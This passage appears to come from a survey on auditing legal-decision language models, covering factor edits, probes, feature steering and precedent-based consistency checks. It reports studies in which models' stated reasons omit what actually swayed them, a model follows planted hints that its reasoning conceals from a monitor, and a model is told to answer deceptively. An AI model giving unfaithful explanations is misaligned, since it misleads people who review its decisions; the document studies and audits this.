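The gap came from the training data. In the original study, ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a network could ignore two of the six conditions and still be right almost every time. Steging and colleagues then trained networks on data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. With 50,000 such cases, a network with one hidden layer scored 98.5% on age and 97.2% on distance. Training on the same number of ordinary cases produced scores of only 60–67%.

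Steging and colleagues also tested networks on real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage. Ten yes-or-no facts decide each case, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases were again very accurate overall. But when the only missing condition was imputability (that the act can be attributed to the person), one network's average output was 0.875, where 0 would have been correct. The researchers conclude that it was wrong in 87.5% of these cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 91–94% accuracy they report on the same test set, which implies errors in roughly half to three-quarters of these cases. Either error rate means the networks had largely failed to learn the condition.

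The same fault could go unnoticed in trade secret cases. If plaintiffs who disclose their information in public (F27) usually have other weaknesses too, a model could predict that they will lose without giving F27 any weight. To check for this, a reviewer needs case files in which only the public disclosure varies and everything else clearly favours the plaintiff. A factor list makes such files easy to specify, and if the model fails, a developer can retrain it on more of them.

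### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the tested model's answer, then predicts the answer to a similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

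gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about records such as those of heart patients and bank customers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Much of this gain may have little to do with self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced the tested model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The unrelated model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to how the tested model reached its answer.

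Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. A justification for deciding in Arden's favor that stressed the nondisclosure agreement would mislead in the same way, because readers would expect Arden to win even without its security measures.

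In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. If the reasoning failed this test, the first model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer, and the researchers trained that model on the successful rewrites.

This worked well for planted hints. On one set of logic questions, a monitor reading the reasoning detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model could still follow the hints. In one example, it wrote that eating a husband's last doughnut was unacceptable, then said it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and did so.

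For ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On law questions, predictions improved just as much for an observer who saw the answer without the reasoning, so the reasoning had not become more informative. Training on hints also didn't carry over to ordinary changes.

Training also helped less with hints against an answer, raising the monitoring score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation poorly. If so, factors defined by an absence, such as F19 (no security measures), may need separate testing.

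A developer could apply the same training to factor edits by rewarding justifications that let a reader tell what the model would decide without F6. However, Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways. For example, it could find for every plaintiff with a nondisclosure agreement and against every plaintiff without one, and truthfully state that rule. A reader could then predict its decisions perfectly, even though they would be bad law.

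### Influences outside the list

Editing factors one by one would not have revealed the effect of Arden's size. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested many influences of this kind. Legal experts listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a criminal sentence, such as the defendant's wealth or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers varied these characteristics in Chinese criminal cases, except where they were legally relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case.

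Across 15 models, changing a characteristic changed the output in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of these changes were probably random, since models can give different answers to identical inputs. But 14 of the 15 models showed more systematic biases than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of the 13 models for which the researchers give a count.

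Someone had to think of those 65 characteristics, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads a sample of files and proposes concepts that might matter. A second model then writes two versions of each file, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. The procedure reports a concept if changing it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

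In loan applications, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications, the explanation for one version described a debt ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the explanation for the other described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, which suggests testing legal files by rewriting one side's account in plainer language and seeing whether that side's chances fall.

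When the researchers deliberately gave a model hidden biases, the procedure found 85% of them. It can find only influences that a person or machine has proposed. It also doesn't distinguish bias from legitimate reasoning. For example, Arden's size might legitimately affect how much security a court should expect of it. In that case, the explanations are flawed because they omitted its size.

### When an edit misleads

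An edit can change more than the reviewer intended. The passage about Arden's two customers establishes F10, which favours Brock, but it might also show that experienced buyers admired the method. If the model rates Arden's chances lower after the passage is deleted, it appears to fail the direction test, but it may only be responding to the loss of the praise. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check for such side effects, and this check rejected 42% of the candidate concepts.

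Deleting a fact is also different from denying it. If the file doesn't mention an agreement, a model may assume that a service contractor signed one, but a sentence saying that Brock refused to sign rules that out. A reviewer may need to try both edits because they test different things.

Factors that usually occur together cause a similar difficulty. Companies that demand nondisclosure agreements also tend to lock their doors, so if someone deletes the security measures from a file, a model may still infer them from the agreement. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Mayne and colleagues add that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when they tried it on cancer records. They instead used pairs of real records that differed in one or two features, but a small collection of decided cases may contain few such pairs.

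*LIBERTy* (2026) instead uses a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. When an edit changes one concept, the program works out what else would change and generates the text to match. For example, without an agreement, Brock might not have known that the method was confidential (F21). The edited file then includes the full consequences of having no agreement, whereas removing only F4 isolates the agreement itself.

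A factor's effect can be completely hidden when another factor supports the same answer. Removing F4, the agreement, lowered Arden's share only from 80% to 78%, perhaps because the security measures (F6) were enough without it. Suppose removing both factors lowered the share to 10%. Removing F6 alone left it at 35%, so the agreement would add 25 percentage points when Arden has no security measures, and the explanations that cited F4 would look much more reasonable.

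Legal verdicts often have more than one sufficient reason. For example, a court may properly rely on both improper means and breach of confidence when either would be enough. Deleting the evidence for one would then leave the verdict unchanged, even though both were reasons for it. A reviewer should therefore remove related factors together before concluding that a cited factor played no part.

### What the tests cost

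Removing the four factors in the new case one at a time, with 50 runs per version, takes 250 runs including the original. Testing every combination takes 800. A case with 12 factors has 4,096 combinations, which would take 204,800 runs, but testing the factors one at a time and in pairs takes 3,950.

Small effects take more runs to detect. To distinguish 78% from 80% with the usual 95% confidence, a reviewer would need around 3,200 runs of each version. Developers can instead spread the runs over many files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with 766 to 2,500 inputs per concept. They cut the cost of testing by about a third by stopping early when a result was already clear or had become unlikely. But an average over many cases doesn't show what happened in Arden's case, and opposite effects in different cases can cancel out.

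It takes less computation to ask the model what would have changed its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models write an edit that should reverse their own answer, then checks whether it does. Applied to factors, this means asking the model to name those whose removal would make it find for Brock. If it named F4, 50 runs without the agreement would be enough to refute the claim. If it named F6, the claim would hold, since Arden wins only 35% of the time without security measures. The method would still miss the influence of Arden's size, because removing it lowers Arden's chances to 60% without reversing the usual decision.

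## Reading factors from a model's internal activations

Editing the case file shows which facts affect a model's decision, but not what happens inside the model. If developers have published the model's weights, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while processing the file. They might find a signal for the nondisclosure agreement (F4) and change it without editing the file.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

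A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. A single number usually mixes several kinds of information, so it means little by itself.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the whole list. For activations h, it computes

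score = w · h + b

where w contains one weight for each number. Researchers fit w and b on labelled passages so that, for example, passages with F4 score higher than passages without it. The language model itself doesn't change.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that breaks activations down into features. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation of h:

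z = σ(hW₁ + b₁)

ĥ = zW₂ + b₂

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for each token. Each feature also has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations when active. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats features as linear probes without known labels, because people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

Such labels can be wrong for text from a specialised field. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature labelled as references to vehicle repairs often responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

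### Finding the 26 factors

Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors in the internal activations of three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used short generated passages, including 6,992 with a factor and 901 without one. One typical passage describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls (F19). They used about half the passages to fit the classifiers and the rest to test them. The human check covered 220 passages, eight for each factor and 12 with no factor.

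For each passage, they averaged the activations over its tokens at three depths in the model. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Probes that used all activations reached an AUC of 0.998 to 1.000 for every factor in every model. Much smaller sets of features also did well. The table gives the average AUC over all factors at each model's middle sampled layer.

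| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at the best of the three layers for each factor. Zhang and Ashley chose that layer using the test passages, which inflates the scores slightly, but the next-best layer typically scored only 0.011 lower.

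An AUC above 0.9 can still mean many false alarms. In Qwen3-8B, the best single feature for disclosure to outsiders (F10) had an AUC of 0.927, so on average a passage with F10 ranked below about 7% of the passages without it. The test set had roughly 3,800 passages without F10, so that 7% is more than 250 passages, while probably only around 130 passages contained F10.

Related factors sometimes share their best single feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, F16 (could be reverse-engineered) and F25 (was reverse-engineered) share one, as do F20 (known to competitors) and F24 (obtainable elsewhere). In the other two models, F24 shares its best feature with F27 (disclosure in a public forum).

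The shared feature for F16 and F25 scored 0.951 on F25, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish the two factors. Passages with F16 alone made up only about 3% of the negative examples, so the feature could have scored that high even if it failed to distinguish any of them from passages with F25. The full activations must distinguish the two factors much better, because they could not have scored at least 0.998 with many such mistakes.

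### Why a readable factor is not enough for an audit

Counting words and word pairs works almost as well on these passages, so the probes might be detecting typical wording, such as "reverse engineering", rather than the legal situation. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing the probes on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

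Other studies have separated the two more clearly. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would resist a false statement about a country's customs. The probes reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.92, 0.14 to 0.23 higher than that of a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used real hospital discharge notes and grouped their expert-assigned diagnosis codes into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The best single features in the Qwen models scored 0.80 to 0.92. They also took the ten best features for each category and tested them on other texts. Only two or three were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", perhaps partly because it is so short, but on average fewer than one was active on full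 notes from a neighbouring category. A similar test of legal factors on real case files seems feasible, though scores would probably be lower than on generated passages.

Even a probe that detects the legal situation may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Zhang and Ashley's models processed passages but did not decide cases, so there was no decision for the factors to influence.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features most aligned with a probe also affect the model's answers. They used a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54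 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar failure in a toy model, where ordinary probes decoded a variable accurately along directions that had little causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite case in image models that count objects. Some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them.

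### Testing use by changing the feature

To test whether a model uses a factor's feature, researchers can suppress or amplify it and see whether the decision and the justification change. Suppose they have found a feature for Arden's security measures (F6). They run the model many times on the unchanged file and record how often it finds for Arden and how often it cites F6. They then suppress the feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, and repeat the runs.

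| Decisions for Arden | Citations of F6 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Both depend on the feature |
| Fall | Stay the same | The decision depends on the feature, but the citation comes from elsewhere, perhaps from rereading the file |
| Stay the same | Fall | The justification cites something the decision didn't need |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Neither depends on the feature, or other features carry the same information |

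Even if both fall, the written reason may not have caused the decision, because the feature could have affected each separately. A fall in both would still be better evidence than a citation alone.

Researchers can also test this link by amplifying the feature while the model reads a copy of the file that omits the security measures. If the model then finds for Arden more often and cites security measures, its justification reflects what is happening inside the model but fails the grounding test, because the file contains no such measures.

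The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes amplifying a feature, usually called steering, as a causal test of what the feature does. But strong steering can move a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value within its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

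Che and Li therefore copy feature values between matched inputs. Let x be Arden's file and x′ a copy without F6, and let z and z′ be the values that the F6 feature naturally takes on each. If p(file, value) is the chance that the model finds for Arden, then

installation = [p(x′, z) − p(x′, z′)] / [p(x, z) − p(x′, z′)]

removal = [p(x, z) − p(x, z′)] / [p(x, z) − p(x′, z′)]

In the earlier example, the model found for Arden in 80% of runs with F6 and 35% without it, a difference of 45 points. If copying the value z into the file without F6 raised the 35% to 53%, installation would be 18/45, or 0.4. If copying z′ into the original file lowered the 80% to 71%, removal would be 9/45, or 0.2. The feature would then account for some of the effect of the security measures, but most of the effect would occur through other parts of the model's computation.

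Installation and removal scores can differ widely. A direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown names scored 0.89 on installation but only 0.07 on removal. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects scored about 0.95 on both.

A model may use a factor even when the factor's removal score is low. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, because the same information was also in other features and at other tokens. Legal factors may be spread out in the same way. For F14 (restricted materials used), using five features instead of one raised Zhang and Ashley's AUC in Qwen3-1.7B from 0.861 to 0.970. Researchers should therefore suppress groups of features and compare the effect with that of suppressing random groups of the same size.

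Some factors may also share features. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the feature for the trade fair talk (F27) might therefore also suppress information that the method was obtainable elsewhere (F24). Zhang and Ashley's method may also have selected features that are less active when a factor is present. Suppressing such a feature could make the model behave as if the factor were there.

### What researchers have tried

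The closest test of a decision and its justification together comes from medicine. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in each of two Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients, cocaine use and incarceration. They amplified this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by no more than 9 points.

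The models had to state the patient's race before answering, and they usually gave the race the researchers had steered them towards. The decision changed, yet none of their reasoning mentioned race as a factor, as in the second row of the table. The steering may have exceeded the feature's natural range, so the experiment doesn't show how much race normally affects these models.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details about the employer to a hiring task produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates by race or gender. In four open models, moving the activations to a neutral midpoint along directions associated with race and gender usually reduced the differences to less than one point. They searched the written reasoning of different, commercial models and found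 no mention of race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain-of-thought. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap did not reliably predict how large the effect was. In examples they examined closely, the written reasoning left out some of the features that mattered.

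Arif and colleagues blocked the model's attention to part of the prompt instead of changing a feature. When a prompt misstated a country's customs, Llama 3.1 8B gave culturally appropriate advice only 18% of the time. Blocking attention to the false statement as the model answered raised this to 58%, almost the same as when the statement was absent. Blocking it in only four of the 32 layers achieved 73% of the improvement. A researcher could similarly block attention to the sentence about Arden's nondisclosure agreement while the model decides, then restore it while the model writes its justification. If the decision stayed the same and the justification still cited the agreement, there would be reason to doubt that the agreement affected the decision.

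In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) suppressed the 0.5% of neurons (individual units in the network) that contributed most to each legal task. On one set of American legal questions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 0.2%, while suppressing random neurons left it at 71.0%. But the questions were multiple-choice, and guessing would have scored far above 0.2%, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer in the required form, not just its knowledge of law. In both Qwen models, suppressing the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, although the damage was more specific to that task when the researchers spared neurons that all the tasks shared.

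None of these experiments changed a legal factor inside a model and then compared its decision with the factors it cited.

### When the readout and the written list disagree

Suppose a model omits F27 from its list of factors in the variant, but a probe strongly detects F27 in the model's activations. This would suggest that the model had encoded something about the chief chemist's public talk, and a reviewer would have good reason to reread that part of the file. The mismatch could reveal that the model chose a label to fit an outcome.

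The disagreement wouldn't show that the talk affected the decision, or that the model deliberately hid it. The model might have evaluated F27 and rejected it because it didn't classify a trade fair as a public forum. The probe might also have responded to the words "trade fair" or to a related factor such as F24. Neither the probe nor the model's list can settle whether F27 applies, which is a legal question.

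Conversely, the model might cite the nondisclosure agreement while the probe finds no sign of F4. If the agreement is in the file, the citation is grounded regardless of the probe's result. The probe might miss F4 because it averages over tokens, which works for a passage of two to four sentences, but in a file of several hundred pages, one sentence about an agreement would barely change the average. The model might also represent the agreement in a way that the probe can't detect.

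Agreement between the probe and the model's list is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Both could correctly indicate F4 because the file contains the words "nondisclosure agreement", even if the order of the parties' names determined the model's decision.

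## Checking decisions for consistency across similar cases

A reviewer can check a model's consistency using only a record of its decisions and the factors in each case, whereas probing the model requires access to its weights. If a model that favours first-named companies has decided several hundred disputes, some of its decisions probably contradict one another. A reviewer could find those contradictions without suspecting the bias, but would first need a rule for when two decisions conflict.

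### The result model

For a case X, let P(X) be the set of factors that favour the plaintiff and D(X) the set that favour the defendant. X is at least as strong as Y for the plaintiff if

P(X) ⊇ P(Y) and D(X) ⊆ D(Y)

Case X is at least as strong for the plaintiff as case Y if X has every plaintiff factor that Y has and no defendant factor that Y lacks. Swapping the plaintiff and defendant factors gives the test for the defendant. Under the result model, a precedent binds every later case that is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

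| Comparison | Does the case have all the winner's factors? | Does it add any factor for the other side? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case and A (plaintiff won) | Yes, F4 and F6 | No | Yes |
| New case and B (defendant won) | No, F27 is missing | Yes, F4 and F15 | No |
| Variant and A | Yes, F4 and F6 | Yes, F27 | No |
| Variant and B | Yes, F10 and F27 | Yes, F4 | No |

Arden must therefore win the new case. In the variant, a decision for either side respects both precedents.

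### When the stated reason binds

The result model does not use what the court wrote. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) sought to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom in new circumstances. His reason model adds the court's reason to the record of each case. A reason consists of some or all of the factors favoring the winner, which the court considered enough to outweigh everything on the other side. If every reason includes all the factors favoring the winner, the reason model becomes the result model, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains.

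Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives a simple test for a contradiction. Two decisions for opposite sides, in cases X and Y, contradict each other if

reason(X) ⊆ Y and reason(Y) ⊆ X

Each case then contains both reasons, and the two decisions rank them in opposite orders.

This test can reject a justification even when either verdict is allowed. Suppose the courts in A and B gave all the factors favoring the winner as their reasons. The test then gives these results for four possible decisions in the variant.

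| Winner | Stated reason | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | F4 nondisclosure agreement | None |
| Arden | F6 security measures | With B, where F10 and F27 outweighed F6 |
| Brock | F27 disclosure in a public forum | None |
| Brock | F10 disclosure to outsiders | With A, where F4 and F6 outweighed F10 |

The result model would accept all four. Under the reason model, a justification for Brock can't rest on the two customers alone, because the plaintiff in A won despite a similar disclosure.

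A model's written reasons can constrain its later decisions in the same way. If the model finds for Arden in the new case and cites only F4, its decision implies that a nondisclosure agreement outweighs disclosure to outsiders. To be consistent, it must then find for a later plaintiff with F4 and F10 but no security measures. If it had cited F4, F6 and F15 together, it could decide that later case either way. A model could therefore avoid many contradictions by always citing every factor that favours the winning side, so a reviewer should also record how narrow its reasons are.

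This check can also catch some unfaithful reasons. In the worked example of factor edits, the explanations nearly always cited the nondisclosure agreement, but Arden won only 35% of runs when its security measures were removed. If one of those explanations gave the agreement as the only reason, the other 65% of runs would contradict it, since F10 is the only factor that could support a decision for Brock.

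Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) warn in *Precedential Constraint* that finding the reason in a real judgment takes close analysis and that readers may disagree about it. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a language model to list its reason as factors. Courts sometimes give several reasons, each sufficient by itself. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest recording each one separately, which would work equally well for a model's reasons.

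They also discuss factors that differ only in strength. Suppose a plaintiff with a unique product lost because it had disclosed its information to outsiders (F10). A later plaintiff with the same product has disclosed its information in a public forum (F27), which is worse for its case. If an analyst lists only F27, the precedent doesn't bind the later case, because F10 is missing. Their remedy is to add the weaker factor wherever the stronger one applies.

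### Constraint issue by issue

Bench-Capon and Atkinson use six real trade secret cases, arranged in an order they chose, to show the advantage of comparing cases by issue. In *National Instruments*, the plaintiff had disclosed its information in negotiations (F1) but won because the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). In *K & G*, the information could be reverse-engineered (F16), but the court accepted that it was valuable because the product was unique (F15).

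*Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, involved both conflicts. Neither precedent decides it when whole cases are compared, because *K & G* had no disclosure in negotiations and *National Instruments* had no reverse-engineerable information. When the cases are compared issue by issue, *K & G* settles value and *National Instruments* settles the confidential relationship, so the plaintiff must win. Earlier decisions settle three of the six cases when compared by issue, but only one when compared as wholes. This advantage depends partly on how one reads the judgments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the court in *Mason* seems to have relied on the plaintiff's security measures, not on its unique product.

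Comparing issues might also settle the variant. The plaintiff in B lost, but the factors in B don't show on which issue. If the court held that the public disclosure (F27) had destroyed the information's value, B binds the variant on value and Brock must win. Arden's nondisclosure agreement no longer distinguishes the variant from B, because the agreement bears on other issues. If the plaintiff in B lost on secrecy efforts instead, the issue of value remains open in the variant. A record of decisions should therefore show who won each issue as well as the case.

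A reviewer has to choose the level at which to compare cases before looking for contradictions. Bench-Capon reports Canavotto and Horty's finding that precedent binds some cases only when the comparison includes the hierarchy's intermediate concerns, and others only when it leaves them out.

### When precedents already conflict

Both models assume that the precedents are consistent with one another, but real ones often aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives two cases that contradict each other. In the first, a plaintiff with security measures (F6) won even though F10 and F16 counted against it. In the second, a plaintiff had security measures and had also been deceived (F26), but lost even though only F16 counted against it. A third case with all four factors would be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the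 defendant as the second, so the precedents require both outcomes.

Horty suggested allowing any decision that adds no new contradiction to those already in the record, and Canavotto worked out what this rule implies. Under this rule, a court in the third case may decide either way if it cites all of the winner's factors, because the two precedents already conflict on how those factors compare. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted, however inconsistent the record is. The modal logic paper instead uses court rank and date, so that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

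*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) studies such conflicts in 201 real decisions about vehicle stops. Because every factor in these cases supports suspicion, a finding of suspicion binds cases with the same factors or more, and a finding of no suspicion binds cases with the same factors or fewer. Some courts found suspicion when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, while others found no suspicion when that factor and several more were present. Some of these contradictions may arise because the same factor can be stronger evidence in one case than in another, as a strong smell of marijuana is better evidence than a few syringes.

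The researchers compared four ways of predicting outcomes from conflicting precedents, along with a random forest that ignored precedents. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each outcome and averages the two scores. In the last column, they assumed suspicion wherever a method made no prediction.

| Method | Cases predicted | Score on those cases | Score on all cases |
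|---|---|---|---|
| Predict only if all binding precedents agree | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Follow the majority of binding precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Let precedents vote according to their track records | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Combine track records as odds (LOPA) | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

About 14% of test cases appear to have had no binding precedent, and another 17% appear to have had binding precedents on both sides. Each test set had only about 40 cases, so the scores are too close to rank the methods, but the simple precedent-based methods did about as well as the random forest.

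For each precedent, LOPA, the researchers' new method, calculates the share θ of earlier cases that came out the way the precedent required. It adds ln(θ/(1 − θ)) for each precedent on the prosecution's side, subtracts it for each one on the driver's side, and corrects for how often each side wins overall. It also drops redundant precedents. In one case, two precedents supported suspicion and one opposed it, so a majority vote would have wrongly predicted suspicion. LOPA correctly predicted no suspicion because one of the two supporting precedents was redundant and the opposing precedent had a better record. LOPA cited an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for the method that let precedents vote.

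These methods predict what courts will do, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a decision is permissible would still need a rule like the one Horty suggested.

### Auditing a decision log

A reviewer can apply the same tests to a log of a model's own decisions:

1. For each case, record the factors, the winner overall and on each issue, and the stated reason. Someone other than the deciding model should assign the factors, because a model that chooses labels to fit its verdicts could keep contradictions out of the log.
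2. Compare every decision for a plaintiff with every decision for a defendant, and flag the pairs that break the chosen rule.
3. Report the rate of contradictions and have a person read the flagged pairs.

The following invented log contains the new case, the variant, and a version of each without security measures.

| Entry | Factors | Winner | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F4, F6, F15, F10 | Plaintiff | F4 |
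| 2 | F4, F15, F10 | Defendant | F10 |
| 3 | F4, F6, F10, F27 | Defendant | F27 |
| 4 | F4, F10, F27 | Plaintiff | F4 |

Each decision is compatible with precedents A and B, but the decisions conflict with one another. Under the result model, entry 4 contradicts entries 2 and 3, because the language model found for the weakest plaintiff and against two stronger ones. Under the reason model, entries 1 and 2 also contradict each other, because the language model first treated the nondisclosure agreement as enough to outweigh disclosure to outsiders, then decided the opposite.

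Canavotto shows that checking a record for contradictions requires comparing only the stated reasons in cases decided for opposite sides. A record with 600 wins for plaintiffs and 400 for defendants needs 240,000 comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

The contradiction rate is harder to interpret. Dividing by all pairs would make almost any model look consistent, because most pairs can't conflict. For the result model, a better denominator is the number of comparable pairs, in which one case is at least as strong as the other for the plaintiff. Five of the six pairs in this log are comparable and two are contradictory, a rate of 40%. A model that decided by coin toss would average 25%, one that found for plaintiffs at random 80% of the time would average 16%, and one that always found for plaintiffs would have a rate of zero. Because the chance rate depends on how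 often the model finds for plaintiffs, a reviewer should shuffle the recorded outcomes among the cases and compare the actual rate with the shuffled one.

Some contradictions come from random variation between runs. If a model finds for Arden in 80% of runs on the same file, two runs will disagree 32% of the time. Running some files more than once shows how much of the contradiction rate this variation explains. One unusual decision can also produce many flagged pairs, so the report should include the smallest number of decisions whose removal would leave no contradictions. In the invented log, that number is one under the result model (entry 4) and two under the reason model (entries 2 and 4).

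### How many cases an audit can reach

CATO's factors can be combined in roughly 67 million ways. Precedent A binds only 8,192 of these combinations, or one in 8,192: those that include F4 and F6 and have no defendant factors except possibly F10 and F16. Precedent B binds half as many.

Real cases contain far fewer factors than a random combination would, which makes them easier to compare. As a rough estimate, if cases have five factors on average and factors occur independently, about one pair in 40 would be comparable. A collection the size of CATO's, with 148 cases, would have about 270 comparable pairs, while a log of 1,000 decisions would have about 12,000. An audit of a large log can therefore estimate a contradiction rate quite well, but it may find no match for a particular unusual case.

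Working issue by issue leaves far fewer combinations of factors to check. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon calculate in *Factors, Issues and Values* that dividing the factors between two issues reduces 67 million combinations to 20,480. With five issues and three factors for each side on every issue, only 320 remain.

The reviewer can also create comparable cases by editing files, as in the direction test. That test applies the idea behind the result model to a pair of cases that differ in one factor. The reviewer can use the log to choose which files to edit, such as those with rare factors.

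### How past decisions influence a model

One obvious way to make a model more consistent is to show it similar past cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects decisions about refunds, warranties and insurance claims. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play but allowed discretion beyond that.

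The researchers used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had found to be close calls under paraphrases of nine public policies. They showed the model each request with three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. The facts of the past cases supported approval under the policy in one set and denial in the other. The researchers also varied the decisions recorded for these cases. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1% of the requests.

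| Recorded decisions | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 32.7 points. But when the model saw no recorded decisions, past cases whose facts warranted approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than past cases whose facts warranted denial.

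The result model accounts for part of this pattern. Past requests that deserve approval are roughly stronger than the new one, and those that deserve denial are roughly weaker. Under this model, a company should approve the new request if it has approved weaker ones and deny it if it has denied stronger ones. DeepSeek's approval rate was highest in the first case and lowest in the second. But correct denials of weaker requests also lowered approval from 59.2% to 28.7%, although they should not affect a stronger request. DeepSeek seems to have copied past outcomes even when they gave it no reason to decide the same way.

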